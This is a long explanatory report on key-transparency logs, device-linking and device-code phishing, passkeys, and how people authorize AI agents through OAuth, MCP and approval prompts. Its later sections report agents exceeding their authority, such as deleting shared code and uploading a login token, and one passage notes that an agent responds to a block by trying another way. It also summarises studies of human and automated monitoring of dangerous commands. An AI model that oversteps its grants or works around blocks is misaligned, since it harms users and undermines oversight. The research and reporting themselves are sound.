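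The logs are very large. Messenger publishes a new root about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys. Apple's log was receiving more than two billion entries a week in 2023, and Apple cited this volume as a reason for starting with an internal auditor. It promised to share its plans for public auditing in 2024. In the meantime, iPhones verify parts of the log themselves and include hashes of it in a small share of encrypted messages so other phones can compare them.

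No common standard is finished yet. McMillion and Linker's protocol was still a draft in November 2026, and Signal built its log from an earlier version.

### The check that still needs a tap

Signal's app regularly and automatically checks its owner's entry in the log, but Yen explains that it looks up a contact's entry only on request. An attacker who controls Signal's servers could therefore leave the log unchanged and send Alice a false key for Bob and Bob a false key for Alice. Each phone would find its owner's entry correct, and Alice and Bob would discover the attack only if one of them opened the safety number screen and tapped the button.

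Tapping the button is far easier than comparing codes, and users don't have to ask a friend for help. But the button is on the safety number screen, and most people never find such screens or see a reason to open them. It's also unclear whether the feature is on by default, since Yen tells users where to disable it and Trail of Bits tells them to enable it in the same menu.

An easier check should at least increase the number of careful users whose checks could expose an attacker. Signal also accepts lookups without a login, which helps keep an attacker from learning which users check, a condition Marlinspike's argument depends on.

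Apple's system checks contacts automatically, but only for people who have opted in. *Use Contact Key Verification on Mac* says that users may first have to update all their devices and sign out of iMessage on any that are too old. Both people in a conversation must turn the feature on before either gets an alert about the other. If one user in 20 turned it on, and their choices were unrelated to their friends' choices, it would protect one conversation in 400.

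Groups benefit most from automation. By Meta's count, a group of 100 would need 4,950 comparisons by hand. With a log, each member's phone can monitor its own entry instead.

All four services have kept the manual check, though they differ on how it compares with the key log. Yen writes that Signal's automatic system provides the same assurance as comparing safety numbers. Meta says that its log does not replace scanning a QR code, and recommends the scan to people who don't want to rely on WhatsApp's servers. Meta's account is more accurate, because two friends who compare codes properly learn at once whether their keys match and don't have to trust an auditor.

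Apple also made the manual check easier. Its phones use Vaudenay's protocol, so the codes are short. The comparison covers an account key that signs the keys of all the owner's devices, so two friends who have compared codes once don't need to do it again when one of them buys a new phone.

### What happens after an alert

A log exposes a false key after phones have already accepted it, so the attacker can read messages until someone notices. Signal's app accepts auditors' signatures that are up to seven days old, because auditors work in the background and can fall behind. Trail of Bits concludes that a malicious server could maintain a split view for up to a week before users saw a warning. Detection may also fail if a phone goes offline for good or, McMillion warns, loses its record of what the log showed earlier.

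Someone under attack could easily mistake the warning for a fault, as some of the Vienna students did in 2016. If Signal's app finds a key in the log that does not belong to its owner, it reports that automatic key verification is "currently unavailable for your device". Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists harmless reasons the feature can also be unavailable, including a wrong time setting and a changed phone number, and assures readers that a missing verification status does not indicate a compromised chat.

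Apple's *If you get an alert from iMessage Contact Key Verification* also lists possible causes of an alert, including a service outage, a device problem, and a sophisticated attacker. For an alert about a contact, it advises users to call or meet the person and compare codes. People who have never practised the manual check therefore have to get it right when something may really be wrong.

Bob may also be unable to prove that his provider attacked him. People lose phones, so providers let them register a new key without a signature from the old one. A provider that inserted a false key can claim that Bob asked for it. Melara and colleagues offered a stricter option in which the old key must sign the new one. Other people's phones would then reject a false key, but a user who lost the old key would also lose the account name.

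### What auditors and logs cannot see

An auditor would approve a false key that the provider had added to the log in the normal way, because the entry would look like one made when a user gets a new phone. Cloudflare's auditor, for example, checks that each numbered root has only one value and that the new tree extends the old one correctly. Only the owner's software can check whether the key is right.

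Auditing also works only if the auditor does not help the provider cheat. Splitting the job among several firms reduces the risk of collusion, but how much depends on how many signatures phones require. If phones accepted any two of three signatures, one dishonest auditor could sign two versions of the log and have a different honest auditor co-sign each. Signal requires all three signatures, so an attacker who controlled Signal and its internal auditor would still need help from both outside firms.

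WhatsApp depends more heavily on Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* explains how to repeat the company's audits, so anyone can catch mistakes in the published log. But if Cloudflare secretly signed a second version of the log for one target, that version would not be among the published files.

Even an accurate log shows only which key belongs to an account. If an attacker takes over Alice's Signal account, the log will correctly list the attacker's key under her number. Signal's automatic check also doesn't cover contacts whose phone number the app doesn't have. If a source gives a journalist only a username, perhaps to stay anonymous, the two have to compare safety numbers instead.

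### Doing without auditors

Yadav and colleagues proposed having the users' own apps detect split views. In one of their designs, apps exchange what the server has sent them. Another makes requests for keys anonymous. To show Bob his true key and Alice a false one, the server has to know which of them sent each request. If it can only guess, and is right half the time, its chance of making no mistakes in ten requests is about one in 1,000. Their final design combines the log with anonymous requests, so apps no longer need to exchange anything.

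In *Fortress*, Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) criticise this work because detection depends on when users happen to communicate, and users can't know whether an attacker has cut off their part of the network. They also argue that software alone is not enough if all messages pass through the provider. If Alice loses her phone and starts again with no keys, the server can give her false keys for everyone she knows and give them a false key for her, so she needs at least one contact outside the server's control.

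Their own design requires a manual check with only one contact per lost phone, as long as the server is honest. After replacing her phone, Alice might scan a housemate's QR code, and her other contacts' apps would accept her new key once a majority of the people around her had confirmed it. If she has 30 contacts, this replaces 30 manual checks with one. The design isn't ready for use because it assumes that every user is always online, but one scan at home is much more realistic than what most ceremonies require.

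### Certificates from an outside authority

Certificates are an older way to avoid manual checks, and websites already depend on them. In messaging, an authority independent of the app would confirm that Bob controlled his phone number or email address and sign a statement tying it to his key. Alice's phone would verify the signature before sending her first message. A hacked messaging server couldn't forge the statement, so certificates would prevent the attack, whereas a log reveals it afterward.

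An authority can sign a false statement. Yadav and colleagues cite a fraudulent certificate from 2011 that the Iranian government was suspected of using to spy on 300,000 Gmail users. Certificate Transparency, the forerunner of key transparency, addressed this kind of risk by publicly logging website certificates. Melara and colleagues argued that it would not suit individuals, because it makes all names public and relies on someone to monitor the whole log. A company may pay for monitoring, but few people would pay to monitor their own name.

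McMillion's draft combines the two approaches. Bob's phone can save the log's proof for his own key and send it with a message, much like a certificate. The recipient's phone can verify the proof without contacting the log.

### A log of agent keys

The four messaging logs cover people's accounts and devices, but the same method could cover AI agents. Suppose Maya's travel company, Skylark, listed its booking agent's key in a public log. Skylark's software would monitor the entry, and Maya's phone would look it up before she connected the agent to her mail and bank card. An impostor who planted a false key under Skylark's name would risk discovery, even if Maya was the only target. The log could also hold the signed descriptions that some agents publish about themselves.

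McMillion warns that a log protects users only if its entries use unique names that users can see. Suppose the log listed Skylark's agent as number 48213, and an app store translated "Skylark Travel" into that number. The store could send Maya to 51907, an impostor's agent, and the impostor's key would match the log's entry for that number. McMillion considers a messaging log with this flaw no better than no log. A web address that Maya can read would be a safer label, although an impostor who had registered a similar address would also have a key that matched its log entry.

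The log shows which key belongs to a name, which answers one of the four questions about Maya's agent. It helps her identify the agent's operator only if she already knows that the name belongs to Skylark. It doesn't show what software is running or whether the agent should have access to her card.

Delays would also do more damage. A warning that comes a week late may still be enough to deter a company from spying on its users, but an agent with a false key could empty Maya's account in minutes. McMillion suggests that some apps could refuse keys that have only just entered the log, to protect users whose phones have lost their records. The same rule could stop an agent from making payments with a new key for the first week, which would give Skylark time to spot a false one. But if Skylark lost its real key, its agent could not pay for anyone's flights for a week.

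## Attacks that get people to approve the wrong device or app

Key logs and safety numbers expose false keys, but an attacker who can persuade Bob to add a device to his account doesn't need a false key. Russian state hackers have used this method and similar ones against politicians, soldiers and journalists. In *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026), the Dutch intelligence services MIVD and AIVD stress that the hackers misused legitimate features of the apps and got victims to complete the steps for them, without exploiting any technical flaw.

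### Three ordinary approvals

Suppose Maya wants to use Signal on her laptop. Following Signal's instructions, she opens the app on the laptop, which displays a QR code. On her phone, she chooses to link a device, unlocks the phone again and scans the code. The laptop can then send and receive her messages. Unlocking the phone confirms that Maya is holding it, but none of these steps requires her to confirm whose device displayed the code.

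Televisions and other devices without a keyboard often instead display a code that the user types on another device. Maya logs in to the video service on her phone and enters the code shown on her television. The service then sends the television a token, a string of characters that works in place of her password. The service can't check whether she read the code on her own television or in a stranger's email.

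The third approval is a prompt that appears on her phone when someone enters her password on a login page. She can approve or deny the login.

| What the user does | What the other party gets | What the user may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a QR code to link a device | The user's messages, and the ability to send more | Whose device displayed the code |
| Types a code to log in another device | A token for the account | Which device is waiting for the code |
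| Taps "Approve" on a prompt | A logged-in session | Who entered the password |

### Invitations that link a device

In November 2024, Microsoft saw a Russian group it calls Star Blizzard emailing people in government, diplomacy and aid to Ukraine. The group invited them to scan a QR code to join a WhatsApp chat, but scanning it linked the attackers' device to the victim's account. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025) describes similar attacks on Signal users that Google's security researchers had found. The attackers put some of the codes on copies of Signal's group invitation pages and others on pages imitating an app Ukrainian soldiers use to guide artillery.

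People scan QR codes to join a group, check a friend's key or link a device, and they can't tell the codes apart by looking. The Bluetooth method confusion attack also relied on people using a genuine code in the wrong procedure.

Comparing safety numbers doesn't reveal the extra device. All the devices on a Signal account share one identity key, so Bob's safety number stays the same and his entry in the key log is still correct. He keeps receiving his messages, and Black warns that the link can go unnoticed for a long time. Bob can find the attacker's device if he checks his list of linked devices. Signal unlinks devices after 45 days of inactivity, but an attacker who keeps reading the messages stays linked.

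The attacker may also get old messages, because Signal offers to copy the user's complete message history and the last 45 days of media to a new device. *More linked devices are on the table (and the Android tablet)* (jlund, 2026) announces that this feature has been extended to more phones and tablets. The user has to choose the transfer, which gives them another chance to notice that something is wrong.

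### Scams that spread between friends

Criminals use device linking too. The security company Gen Digital named one such campaign GhostPairing, which first appeared in Czechia, according to *GhostPairing campaign abuses WhatsApp device linking to hijack accounts* (Paganini, 2025). Victims received a message from a friend's hijacked account, such as "Hey, I just found your photo!", with a link to a fake page that gave them a code to enter in WhatsApp. According to TechRadar's *WhatsApp user warning*, WhatsApp displays a clear message that a device is being added, but researchers say many users overlook or misunderstand it.

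By August 2026, WhatsApp scammers were asking people to vote for a friend in a ballet or dog competition. Mascellino (2026) reports in *WhatsApp Scam Hijacks Accounts via Linked Devices Feature* that some told their targets to open the linked device settings and type in a code. The scammers then asked the victims' friends and family for money. Because nobody had logged in with a password, the victims received no login alerts.

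Typing a code is a forced step, but here the people who copy the code correctly are the ones who lose their accounts.

Such a scam can spread even if nearly everyone ignores it. Suppose each hijacked account sends the message to 200 contacts and one in 100 falls for it. Each account then leads to two more, so a scam that starts with one account hijacks about 1,000 new ones in the tenth round alone. Shared contacts would slow the spread, but the scam can keep growing as long as each victim leads to more than one other. A few careful users can protect everyone else from false keys by exposing the attacker, but in these scams a few careless users put all their contacts at risk.

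### Support staff who ask for codes

In the Russian campaign against Signal users, the attackers more often posed as "Signal Support" and asked for the verification code and PIN that would let them take over the victim's account. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) distinguishes this from device linking, because a takeover locks the owner out. Victims are therefore more likely to notice a takeover.

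The FBI and CISA reproduce several of the messages. In one, the attackers claimed to have blocked a suspicious login and asked for the code to keep the account safe. They added that the login would be approved automatically if the user ignored the message, so doing nothing seemed dangerous. In another, they asked for the code while warning the user not to tell it to anyone, "Not even Signal employees". The warning might have reassured someone who remembered the usual security advice.

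*Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Amnesty International's security lab found more than 13,700 phone numbers in the attackers' database in January 2026. According to German media, the victims included two government ministers and the president of the parliament. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service was also a victim. The FBI and CISA put the number of hijacked accounts worldwide in the thousands. These figures don't give a success rate, because the phone numbers come from one database in one month and the hijacked accounts from the whole campaign.

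By June, the attackers were also asking for backup recovery keys, which unlock a user's stored messages. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) warns that a stolen key still works if the victim opens a new account with the same number. Generating a new recovery key stops this, but the attackers keep any backup they have already downloaded.

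Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings* describes Signal's response. The app now warns that profile names are not verified, asks for a second confirmation before users accept a message request, and reminds them that Signal will never ask for their codes. These changes should help against strangers who pose as support staff, but an attacker who has hijacked a friend's account can message the user without a request.

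Meta (2026) announced in March that WhatsApp would warn users when a request to link a device looked suspicious and show them where the request came from. Warning only about suspicious requests should cause fewer false alarms than warning about every changed key. Meta did not say how many scams the warning stops, and an attacker may be able to disguise the location by connecting through a computer near the victim.

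### Meeting invitations with a login code

Attackers disguised their locations this way in a campaign against Microsoft accounts. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes attacks since August 2024 on governments, charities and companies in Europe, North America, Africa and the Middle East. The attackers first posed as a prominent person in a messaging app to win the target's trust. They then emailed an invitation to an online meeting, in which the "meeting ID" was actually a login code for the attackers' own device.

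Targets who typed the code into Microsoft's login page gave the attackers access to their accounts. Checking the web address would not have exposed the attack, because the page was genuine. The attackers searched victims' email for words such as "password" and "ministry" and sent further invitations to the victims' colleagues. In July 2026, Microsoft attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

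Microsoft's login page asks users to confirm that they are signing in to the app they expect. But the day after publishing its report, Microsoft found that the attackers had begun making their requests in the name of a genuine Microsoft program. The name shows which program is asking for access, but that program may be running on an attacker's computer.

Microsoft advises organisations to block logins by device code wherever they can. Few office workers need to log in on a television, so the block protects most of them with little disruption, and they don't have to spot the attack themselves.

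### Repeated prompts and number matching

An attacker who has stolen Maya's password can try to log in again and again, sending her a new prompt each time. She may approve one by accident or just to make them stop. In 2022, Uber said an attacker had entered its systems after a contractor received repeated prompts and finally accepted one.

Even a small chance of approval adds up. If Maya has a 1% chance of approving each prompt, she has about a 39% chance of approving at least one of 50. Limiting the number of prompts helps, and so does number matching, in which the login page displays a number that the user must enter on the phone. When an attacker tries to log in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so Maya doesn't know what to enter.

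Some systems ask users to choose from three numbers, so a random tap is right a third of the time. If Maya guessed whenever she would otherwise have approved, the attacker's chance over 50 prompts would fall from 39% to about 15%. If she had to type a two-digit number instead, it would fall to about 0.5%. These figures are only illustrations, since real people might guess less often or get more careless as the prompts continue.

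Number matching is much weaker if the attacker can communicate with Maya. Someone posing as the IT department can phone her and read out the number, or a false login page can copy the number from the real page and show it to her. She then types a number the attacker gave her, as the people who received the false meeting invitations did.

### How a passkey checks the website

Passkeys remove the code that the user could pass on. Suppose Maya has an account with Skylark, her travel company, at skylark.example.

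1. Create. Her phone generates a pair of keys for that address, keeps the private key and sends Skylark the public one.
2. Challenge. When she logs in, Skylark's site sends a new random number.
3. Match. Her browser reads the address of the page she is on and looks for a passkey made for it.
4. Sign. Maya unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint or a PIN, and the phone signs the random number together with the address.
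5. Verify. Skylark checks the signature with her public key, and checks that the number and address are correct.

Suppose an email takes Maya to skylark-login.example, which looks exactly like Skylark's page. She might type a password there, but her browser finds no passkey for that address. The false site can't request her passkey for skylark.example, because the browser supplies the address itself. If Maya had once made a passkey for the false site, Skylark would reject its signature, which would contain the wrong address and come from a key that Skylark doesn't know.

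Evidence from real attacks supports this design. In 2019, Google reported that over a year of attacks against its users, phone prompts had stopped 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 90% of targeted ones. No user who relied only on security keys, which are small devices tied to a website in the same way as passkeys, had fallen for targeted phishing. People who choose security keys are probably more careful than average, but the browser checks the website's address however careful the user is.

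### What passkeys leave to the user

Maya still has to find the right site when she first signs up. If she signs up on an impostor's site, her passkey will securely log her in to that site. Skylark also has to let her in if she loses her phone. If it accepts a password and an emailed code instead, an attacker can use a fake site to tell her that passkeys aren't working and ask for the password and code.

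A passkey also doesn't stop the meeting-invitation attack. The victim is on the genuine login page, so the browser finds the right passkey and the signature is valid, but the service gives the token to the attacker's device. The passkey confirms only that Maya is logging in to the right site, so the site must separately check whether she wants to let in the other device.

### What an approval screen should show

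An approval screen should show which device or app the user is connecting to which account, who started the request and what the other party will be able to do. For device linking, it might read: "Add a new computer to your Signal account? It will be able to read your messages and send messages as you. Continue only if you are using that computer now." Someone who thinks they are voting for a friend's dog is more likely to notice the mistake on this screen than on one that asks only for a code.

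The second item is the hardest for software to establish. The FBI and CISA advise people never to share codes for an action they did not initiate. But people who open their own settings to vote in a dog competition believe they started the process, and the phone has no sign that a scammer told them to.

Because people may misread even a clear screen, software should check what it can. When someone uses a passkey on a phone to log in on a computer, the phone scans a QR code and then uses Bluetooth to confirm that the computer is close by. Messaging apps could require the same check before linking a device. A scammer in another country would fail it even if the victim scanned the code and ignored every warning. The check would not stop someone holding the phone, such as the Russian forces who, according to Black, linked Signal accounts on phones captured in Ukraine.

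Checking that a device is nearby doesn't help with software that runs in a distant data centre, as most AI agents do. The service that grants access has to identify the software and limit what it can do, because a user can follow every step correctly and still approve the wrong software.

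## How people connect to AI agents and approve their actions, 2024 to 2026

When Maya gives Skylark's agent access to her mail, her mail provider has to identify the software and limit what it can do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the leading standard for such connections, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in 2024 to give AI programs a common interface to outside tools and data. The original design had no authentication, but later versions rely on OAuth, the standard behind the pages where people allow an app to use an account. With OAuth, Maya can give an agent limited access to her mail without telling it her password.

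### From installation to access token

Suppose Maya installs Skylark's app and taps "Connect my email". *Authorization*, part of the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, sets out what happens next.

1. Refusal. The agent requests her messages from the mail provider's server. The server refuses, and replies with directions to the provider's login service and a list of the permissions, called scopes, that the request needs.
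2. Introduction. The agent gives the login service a web address, such as skylark.example/agent.json, where Skylark has posted the agent's name and other details.
3. Consent. Maya's browser opens the mail provider's own page. She logs in, sees which app wants access and to what, and taps "Allow".
4. Exchange. The browser carries a one-time code back to the agent, which trades it for an access token. Before step 3, the agent committed to a secret number by sending its hash. It now reveals the number, so a thief who intercepted only the code can't use it.
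5. Use. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the server checks that the token is valid and meant for that server.

Maya takes part only in the third step. Afterwards, the token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief's requests look like the agent's own. The MCP specification therefore recommends tokens that expire quickly.

If the agent has permission only to read mail and later tries to send some, the server refuses again and lists the missing scope, and Maya gets a second consent page. This lets an agent start with little access and request more when it needs it. But if the server's first refusal lists no scopes, the agent normally requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* justifies this by saying that the user can then decide, but it also warns that people abandon consent pages that list too many permissions.

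Connecting Maya's card may take the same steps if her card company runs an MCP server. If she types the card number into Skylark's app instead, no consent page limits what the agent can spend.

| Step | What Maya sees | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the app | A name and a publisher | Who operates it? | Whether this is the company she has in mind |
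| Consent page | A name, a web address and a list of permissions | Who operates it? What may it do? | Whether the address is really Skylark's |
| Access token | Nothing | Which key is this? (only if the agent signs its request for the token) | Who else has a copy of the token |
| Approval prompt | One proposed action | What may it do? | What the action will lead to |

Maya can't tell from anything in the table what software is running. MCP lets login services demand attestation but doesn't require them to. Skylark can post a public key along with the agent's name, so the login service can check the agent's signature before issuing a token. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a draft standard that MCP uses for the second step, recommends this for any program that can keep a private key safe. Maya never has to look at the key, which is better than asking her to compare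 digits.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so all of this applies only where developers choose to use it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) concludes that the protocol helps systems work together but does not establish trustworthy delegation.

### An agent can choose its own name

The name on the consent page comes from the file that the agent's operator posted. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the login service to check that the file is well formed and contains the same web address that the agent gave, but doesn't require anyone to check that the name is true. An impostor can post a file at skylark-trips.example with the name "Skylark Travel" and a copy of Skylark's logo. Parecki and Smith warn of this kind of impersonation.

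An older method offered less protection because it let any program register with a login service under any name. South objected that this created large numbers of anonymous clients, and the July 2026 revision discourages new use of the method. With the newer method, the impostor at least has to control a web address. Parecki and Smith recommend displaying the address's hostname so that users can see whom they are authorizing, but Maya still has to know that Skylark's real address is skylark.example.

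On a desktop computer, even the right address can mislead Maya. Many desktop agents receive the one-time code at "localhost", an address that means "this computer". *Security Best Practices* describes a malicious program on her computer that presents the address of Skylark's genuine file and waits for the code at localhost. The consent page then displays Skylark's real name, and the malicious program gets the token.

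Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorization page to show where the authorization code will be sent, and recommends an extra warning if the only destination is localhost. But legitimate desktop agents would trigger the same warning, so nearly all of these warnings would be false alarms, like the security warnings a messaging app shows when a friend gets a new phone.

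Login services could also withhold an agent's name until enough users have authorized it. Slides from a meeting of the IETF, the internet standards body, propose showing only the web address at first, on a bright red consent page with a giant warning. The warning would disappear after about ten users had authorized the agent, and the name would appear after about 100. This would make a copied name less useful on the first day of a scam. But an attacker who could create 100 accounts might get around the restriction, and a small honest company would look suspicious to its first customers.

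### Connections without a proper consent page

MCP's authorization steps generally do not cover tools that run on the agent owner's computer. These tools take their passwords or tokens from the computer's settings. If an app offers to install such a tool with one click, *Security Best Practices* requires it to show the exact command it will run, label the operation as potentially dangerous, and let the user cancel. One of the guide's examples of a malicious command starts an ordinary-looking package and then sends the user's private login key to another website. A programmer might spot the second step, but Maya would not understand the code she was being asked to approve.

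A consent page can also fail to appear because Maya approved something similar before. Suppose she reaches her calendar through a go-between service that identifies itself to the calendar company the same way for every agent. She approves the go-between once, and the calendar company stores a cookie in her browser so it won't ask again. An attacker registers an agent with the go-between and sends Maya a link. When she clicks it, the calendar company finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The go-between then passes its own one-time code to the attacker, who can use her calendar without her approval. To prevent this, MCP requires a go-between to display its own consent page for each new agent, showing the agent's name, the permissions and the address that will receive the code.

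An agent that controls Maya's browser avoids the whole procedure. South points out that agents that click and type on web pages bypass the controls built for programs. If Maya is logged in to her mail in that browser, the mail provider may see only her usual session.

### Pairing codes for personal agents

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its documentation calls two ceremonies "pairing", and both involve a code.

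The first controls who may talk to the agent. When pairing is on, a stranger who messages the agent receives an eight-character code that expires after an hour. The agent ignores the message until its owner approves the code. By default, each messaging app can have only three requests waiting. This limits how many approval prompts strangers can trigger, but three strangers could also block a friend's request for an hour.

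The danger is that the owner approves the wrong person, not that someone guesses a code, since eight characters from an alphabet of 32 allow about a trillion codes. If a friend phones and reads out the code, the owner learns that the friend controls the account that received it. But the owner can also approve a request directly from the list of waiting requests, without this check.

If the agent's privileged commands have no owner yet, the first person approved becomes the owner and can answer prompts about running commands. Later approvals grant only the right to chat. This resembles trust on first use, except that approving the wrong person first gives a stranger control of the agent.

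The second ceremony adds a phone or computer to the agent's network. The owner sends the agent the message "/pair", receives a setup code, pastes it into the app on the new device, and then reviews and approves the request. The setup code contains a temporary token, so the owner has to keep it secret like a password, whereas the chat code is meant to be shared with the owner. Bluetooth users had the same difficulty with two six-digit codes that needed different handling.

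OpenClaw requires new approval when a paired device asks for more access or changes its public key. The device keeps its old permissions while a request for more access waits for the owner. Permission to chat should also be separate from permission to add devices, but that separation failed in some versions. GitLab's *Non-owner chat senders could issue device-pairing bootstrap codes* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone allowed to give the agent commands in a chat create setup codes.

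The chat ceremony protects the agent's owner from strangers, but it doesn't help the friend on the other side of the chat, who has no code to check whose agent is answering.

### What people do with approval prompts

Users consent through OAuth once, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, and the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of requests later. Many agents therefore also ask users to confirm individual actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls the first kind of permission a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and the second an approval, which confirms one sensitive action or widens the grant.

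People already paid little attention to permission screens before AI agents existed. In 2012, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 more in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed an app.

The largest set of figures on agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026.

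Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. About half of the users active in June 2026 had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

More experienced users more often let the agent approve everything. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of that gap may exist because cautious people stop using the product sooner.

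Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small. At least some of these users have stopped checking each step in advance and instead watch for problems as the agent works.

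A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Suppose a programmer sees 50 prompts a day for 250 days a year, and one in 5,000 is dangerous. Only two or three of the year's 12,500 prompts would be dangerous, so a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.98%. A programmer with a 97% approval rate would refuse 375 prompts, nearly all for reasons other than danger. To measure how often people catch dangerous prompts, researchers have to insert some deliberately and count how many are refused.

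### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command when asked to approve it. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers working on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to the dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

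The software blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the software would have allowed. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the software alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but people who click quickly may also account for part of the drop, if they refuse less often and see more prompts in the same time.

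People at work might do better than this result suggests, since the testers had none of their own files at risk and Anthropic published the result to support a change in its own product. But the catch rate would have to be several times higher to be reassuring, and people in a paid evaluation may be more vigilant than a tired programmer.

Since August 14, 2026, the automated check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. It hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. For the programmer with 12,500 prompts, that would be about 50 false alarms a year. A person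 would learn to ignore that many, but the agent responds to a block by trying another way.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, but the experiment gives little reason to think they will do it well unless such reviews are rare.

### Prompts that people can't judge

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these cases to users who had turned prompts off and 31 to prompts that didn't give enough information, with some overlap. In one case, the prompt displayed a routine command to run a setup script, so anyone who approved the command also approved whatever was inside the script. Because the sample includes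 only reports of problems, it can show how prompts fail but not how often.

Claude Code's users reject requests more often when they can read what they are approving. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with security, since people also reject a plan when they want something else built. Even so, they pay more attention to plans than to commands.

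People who pay attention to an agent's work can still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised programming agents whose work could contain hidden defects. They ran tests and looked at the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. The students who believed they had verified Bob made a similar error. They assumed that because they had put some effort into checking, the check had worked.

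*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who said they supervised agents more closely when a task felt risky and less closely when they trusted the agent, were short of time or were tired. They also wanted to know whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened, none of which is shown by a prompt that reads only "Allow this command?"

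Most of this evidence comes from people who write software. Maya might do better, because her prompts would be fewer and easier to read, such as "Book the 9:40 to Lisbon for €240?" She could also set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests plain-language rules that people without software backgrounds wrote based on an action's consequences. It also notes that any permission given in advance may not fit the situation that later arises. For example, a limit of €300 per flight would stop the agent from rebooking Maya on the last plane home during a strike if the seat cost more.

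### Where the comparison with messaging breaks down

Approval prompts and key-change warnings both interrupt people much more often than attacks occur. Alice, with her 30 contacts, sees about ten key-change warnings a year, while Anthropic estimates that approval prompts require a programmer to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A programmer could therefore form in one morning whatever habit Alice forms over several years.

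The kind of harm differs too. Someone who intercepts Alice's messages can read and alter them, while an agent with Maya's authority can also delete her mail, write to her employer or spend her money, and she may be unable to undo what it did.

An agent can do damage without an attacker, unlike in messaging, where the danger comes from one. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. No identity check would have prevented either incident, because the right agent was working for the right person in both.

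An unchanged key is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a person. If Bob's key hasn't changed, Alice is almost certainly still writing to Bob's phone, and Bob is much the same person as last week. But Skylark can replace the AI model behind its agent overnight, rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to new tools without changing its key or web address, so trust on first use gives no warning. Otsuka and colleagues note that such changes can alter an agent's behaviour after someone verifies it but before it acts.

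OAuth doesn't fill this gap. Parecki and Smith suggest that a login service could ask for fresh consent when the name, keys or other details in an agent's posted file change, but they leave this to the service. The file doesn't have to mention the model. If Skylark lets its web address expire, whoever registers the address next can take over the agent's identity.

### The wrong agent and the wrong action

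Failing to check an agent's identity is a different mistake from approving a bad action. Suppose Maya connects the real Skylark agent and approves a flight on the wrong date without reading the prompt. She loses the price of a ticket, but she can still read the next prompt before approving it.

If Maya connects an impostor's agent, it may never ask for her approval. In Claude Code, the agent's own software pauses to ask, and an impostor can leave that step out. That leaves only the limits that other companies enforce. If she granted permission only to read her mail, her mail provider will still refuse to send messages, and it will show its own consent page if the agent requests more access. But an agent that can read all her mail can already copy it. One unchecked connection can therefore do more harm than many careless approvals.

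The behavioural studies above mostly measure the second mistake. Anthropic's testers, the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* and the people writing rules all worked with an agent the researchers supplied. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) likewise gave people an agent to supervise, OpenAI's Operator, on websites designed to manipulate them. *Are You Sure?* (2026) exposed 303 people to attacks delivered through an agent and compared three kinds of warning, from a passive notice to an alert that stopped the user's work.

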